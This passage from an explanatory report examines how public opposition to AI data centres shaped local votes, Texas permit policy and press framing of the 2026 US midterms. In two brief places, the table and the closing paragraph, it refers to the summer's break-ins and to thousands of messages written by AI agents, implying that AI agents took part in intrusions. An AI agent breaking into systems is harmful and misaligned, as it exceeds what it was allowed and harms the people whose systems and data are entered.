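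Residents have also won without a public vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) reports that opponents in Mason, Michigan, collected 700 signatures against a data-centre ordinance they thought too weak. The council had to repeal the ordinance or put it to the voters, and on 16 March it voted four to two to repeal it.

State politicians' motives are harder to judge. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", then announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin describe an immense public backlash between the two statements. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that the state was still issuing some permits, and Texas then shut down its automatic system. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called his pause one "in name only". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thinks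 public pressure explains Abbott's reversal, but says he never saw the governor's private polls.

The next table sorts these and other decisions by how well the public record ties them to public worry.

| Decision | What came before | Link to public worry |
|---|---|---|
| Local restrictions on data centres, 2026 | Campaigns by residents | Direct: the voters decided |
| Repeal of Mason's ordinance | A petition with 700 signatures | Direct: the petition forced a choice |
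| Developer's withdrawal from Monterey Park | Local opposition and a planned ballot measure | Probable |
| Texas's halt to permits | A growing backlash in an election year | Probable, though the halt was incomplete |
| Brockman's withdrawn $25 million | Protest by OpenAI's staff | Strong, but the protesters were employees |
| White House accord | Break-ins, Coxon's thread, alarming polls | Worry only preceded it |
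| State AI laws of 2024 and 2025 | Years of debate about AI | September's alarm came too late |

The direct cases all concern data centres. Neighbours complained mainly about noise, water, pollution and electricity bills, and some of them would have fought a warehouse or a chemical plant just as hard. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard broader objections in his focus groups. Participants called data centres "soulless", suspected they were used for surveillance, and were unmoved when told that they also run Netflix and satellite navigation. So data centres may be the one part of AI that people anxious about it can vote against.

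None of the decisions in the table that plainly followed from public pressure were about extinction, because Americans had no ballot measure, permit or local council through which to express their fear of it. That fear may still have had an effect.

Demand for action can also lead to weaker measures than campaigners want. South Dakota's lawmakers considered a statewide halt to data centres but, as MultiState explains, passed a law that stops the state from limiting local power to regulate or ban them. The law moved the decision closer to worried residents without committing the state to either side.

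### How the election became an AI story

Within two days of the vote, news outlets were also presenting the 2026 midterms as a story about AI, though most people had voted on prices, corruption and Trump. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote in *TIME* that opposition to data centres had helped to shape key races. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, wrote in *The Intercept* that the clearest lesson was that people hate data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted more carefully that data-centre regulation itself was not on most ballots, though the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on it in their platforms.

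All three articles have some basis in fact, since the local votes were overwhelming and the winning candidates did campaign on the subject. They also show how agenda-setting can influence politicians as well as voters. Reporters who cover AI look for its role in an election and find one, and politicians then read that AI decided the election, or find it useful to say so. Representative Greg Casar of Texas called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and Cato reports that Sanders used the data-centre votes to call for a national ban.

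The press covers such statements, and the people who lost have reasons to answer them. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports a critic's charge that the committee meant to intimidate lawmakers, while the committee's spokesman called for a "broad coalition". Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, celebrated "a crushing blow" to the industry, although seven of the 17 candidates his group had backed lost.

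The new Congress will probably give reporters more material for stories about AI. A law needs 60 senators and a willing president, but a committee majority is enough to hold a hearing and demand documents. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology companies would have to plant new forests for all the subpoenas. If committees demand the records of the summer's break-ins, reporters will have thousands more messages written by AI agents to choose from.
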